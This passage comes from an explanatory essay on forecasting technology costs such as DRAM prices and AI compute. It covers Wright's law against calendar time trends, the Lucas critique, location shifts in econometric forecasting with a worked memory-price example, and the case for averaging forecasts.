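In three datasets, progress that came with the passage of time accounted for between a third and 60% of the fall in costs, and growing production experience accounted for the rest.

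| Data | Share of the decline that followed the calendar |
|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 54% |

This is the best evidence so far that production itself can lower costs, but exactly how much it lowered them is uncertain. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when each branch could have its own time trend. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also had to estimate how much factories had produced before the war, and they had no product-level data on military research, which was growing at the same time. The estimated effect of experience may therefore include some of the effect of research.

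Memory chips are very different from armoured cars, so the same split may not apply to DRAM. But suppose growth in cumulative production also accounted for half of the decline in DRAM's cost. If cumulative production then grew at half its old rate, the decline would slow by a quarter, and DRAM would become 29 times cheaper in ten years. For the same scenario, the forecast is 90 times cheaper using the time trend and 9.5 times cheaper using Wright's law.

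A policy can provide a similar test if its timing is unrelated to how fast the technology is improving. For example, a government might buy a large number of chips for military reasons while demand for a comparable type of chip stays the same. If the first type then falls in price faster, the extra production is a likely reason. A subsidy for a chip that engineers already expect to improve quickly would provide much weaker evidence.

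Forecasters can also measure an intermediate step. If production lowers the cost of chips by helping engineers find defects, the share of working chips should rise after production rises and before the cost falls. If that share doesn't change, the explanation is probably wrong, even if Wright's law still fits the prices. Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of AI models within the same family was a partial check of this kind, because it isolated the direct effect of training compute.

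### When a policy changes the relation

A relation between two quantities can hold for decades and still fail when someone tries to use it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas considered models of the form

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, shocks)

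where θ stands for the parameters that describe how people and companies behave. Forecasters estimate θ from the past and then change the policy in the model to see what happens. But people choose their behaviour partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do. If the policy changes, their expectations change, and so does θ.

Lucas's best-known example is the relation between inflation and output. Suppose companies produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. As long as inflation varies around 2%, output will be higher in years when inflation is higher, and a regression will show a stable relation. A government might therefore raise inflation permanently to 6% to increase output, but the effect would disappear once companies expected 6%.

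Wright's law could fail in the same way. Lafond and colleagues mention a theory that costs fall with experience because companies expect to sell more when their production is growing, and so invest more in research. If this is right, a government that buys a million extra chips in a single year may get little of the cost reduction that Wright's law implies, because chipmakers have no reason to expect the demand to last. A ten-year commitment to buy chips could lower costs much more, even before most of the chips are made.

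The critique is a strong reason to prefer structural models for policy questions, if they represent the choices people would make under the new policy. A model that misrepresents those choices, as GATE does by assuming an idealised planner, can fail as badly as a trend line.

Lucas considered the problem "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. He noted that economic forecasters did well partly because they kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, but said this success was no evidence that the equations could predict the effects of a new policy. In a footnote, he remarked that a random walk is probably a good description of how technology changes production. Farmer and Lafond later used the same kind of process to model technology costs.

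### When the correct model forecasts worse

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied what they call location shifts, in which a quantity moves to a new level that the model doesn't include. In *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Hendry (2008) explains that variables with no causal role can then give better forecasts than the true causes, even if the model described the past perfectly.

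Suppose a gigabyte of memory has always sold for 1.25 times its production cost, which falls by 20% a year. One forecaster knows every future production cost and has a causal model that includes this markup. Another knows nothing about costs or markups and subtracts 20% from the latest price. In year 1, a lasting shortage raises the markup to 2 times cost.

| Year | Production cost | Actual price | Causal model | Latest price less 20% |
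|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | – |
| 1 | $3.20 | $6.40 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $2.56 | $5.12 | $3.20 | $5.12 |
| 3 | $2.05 | $4.10 | $2.56 | $4.10 |

Both methods miss the shift in year 1. After that, the simple rule is exactly right, while the causal model is 37.5% too low every year until someone changes the markup.

The rule has a cost, because it carries any temporary disturbance into the next forecast. Suppose the logarithm of the price also has random yearly noise with variance s², and the shift changes its level by d. The average squared errors after the shift are

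causal model: d² + s²

simple rule: 2s²

The simple rule does better if the shift, d, is larger than the typical noise, s. In the example, d is ln(2/1.25), or 0.47. If s is 0.1, the squared error is 0.23 for the causal model and 0.02 for the rule. Without a shift, the causal model has half the squared error of the rule. The causal model would also do better if the shortage ended after one year. The price in year 2 would then be $3.20, as the causal model predicts, and the rule's forecast would be 60% too high.

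Location shifts have caused forecasting failures. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry show a series of forecasts of US output that stayed too high well into the recession of 2008, because the models kept predicting a return to the old path. For the United Kingdom, a method designed to adapt quickly to shifts forecast output from 2008 to 2012 much more accurately than a conventional one. Its designers knew that it misrepresented the economy, so its accuracy is not evidence of how the economy works.

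A forecaster can often keep the causal model and correct the level of its forecasts. After year 1, multiplying the production cost by the new markup of 2 gives the right price for year 2. If the production cost then falls by only 10% in year 3, the corrected model still gives the right price of $4.61, while the simple rule gives $4.10. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* recommends this general strategy of combining causal information with a method that adapts to shifts.

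The simple rule can't replace the model for policy, however, because it would give the same forecast whether or not the government was about to subsidise memory production. *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2001) also points out that a good statistical forecast may itself lead to a change in policy, as the 2008 exascale study's power forecast may have done.

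Clements and Hendry's result applies only partly to computing. Restarting a forecast from the latest value corrects for a shift in level, such as a jump in memory prices, but not for an outdated growth rate, such as one estimated before the slowdown in computations per joule.

A forecaster could also update the growth rate using recent data, but recent growth is noisy. For DRAM, using only the latest yearly change instead of all 36 nearly triples the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast. Averaging the last four changes, similar to a compromise that Castle and Hendry illustrate with economic data, still raises the standard deviation by about two thirds. This average works much better for forecasting next year's price than the price in ten years.

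### Simple models, complex models and averages

Green and Armstrong's *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), the largest review of simple and complex forecasting methods, covered 32 papers with 97 comparisons. No paper's evidence favoured complex methods on balance. In the 25 papers that reported the size of the errors, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average than simple ones. Green and Armstrong called a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can easily understand it, which is not the same as having few parameters. The comparisons came mostly from business, economics and similar fields rather than technology.

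Nagy and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Of the two formulas with an extra explanatory variable, Nordhaus's failed outright and SKC's did worst at long horizons. But Wright's law, which includes a possible cause, did slightly better than the plain time trend, which has the same number of constants. The poor forecasts seem to come from estimating more constants than short cost records can support. A model that takes its extra constants from physics or laboratory measurements avoids this problem.

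Some evidence also favours starting with a complex model. Castle and Hendry report simulations in which a forecaster began with many candidate variables and used statistical tests to discard the weak ones. The resulting forecasts were usually almost as good as those from the true equation. But this approach needs enough data to tell weak variables from strong ones, and most technology series are too short for that.

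Simple trends are also at a disadvantage when a known limit is close. If a forecast assumes that energy efficiency grows by 40% a year from the H100's level, it stays below Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for conventional chips after ten years, but reaches four times that estimate after 20. Most studies of simple methods cover quantities with no such limit, or forecast periods too short to reach one.

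Averaging several forecasts is often safer than choosing one. In simulations described by Castle and Hendry, averaging one-step-ahead forecasts from a causal model, a method that adapts to shifts and a simple statistical model frequently came close to the lowest error. Averaging helps because when one forecast is too high and another is too low, their errors partly cancel. Hendry and Clements (2004), in *Pooling of forecasts*, found that a plain average can even beat one with weights estimated from past performance when location shifts occur. A method that did well before a shift may do badly after it, so giving it a high weight can increase the error.

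Equal weights make sense especially in computing, because forecasters have few completed ten-year forecasts from which to estimate better weights. Castle and Hendry advise removing very bad methods first, and a method whose forecast breaks a physical limit is an obvious candidate.

Averaging Moore's law and Wright's law improves forecasts only slightly while production grows normally. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, together they are worth only 1.05 independent forecasts. Averaging matters more when production slows and the two forecasts diverge. If growth in cumulative production halves, the geometric mean of the two DRAM forecasts is a 29-fold improvement, the same as if time and production had each accounted for half of past improvement. A forecaster who doesn't know which law is right could reasonably use that figure, with a range wide enough to include both laws' forecasts.

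Averaging on the logarithmic scale also keeps linked forecasts consistent. Suppose one forecaster expects spending on training to grow fourfold and compute per dollar to double, while another expects spending to double and compute per dollar to grow fourfold. Both expect eight times as much compute. The ordinary average is threefold growth in both spending and compute per dollar, which implies nine times as much compute. Averaging the logarithms gives 2.83-fold growth in each, which implies the eightfold increase that both forecasters expect.
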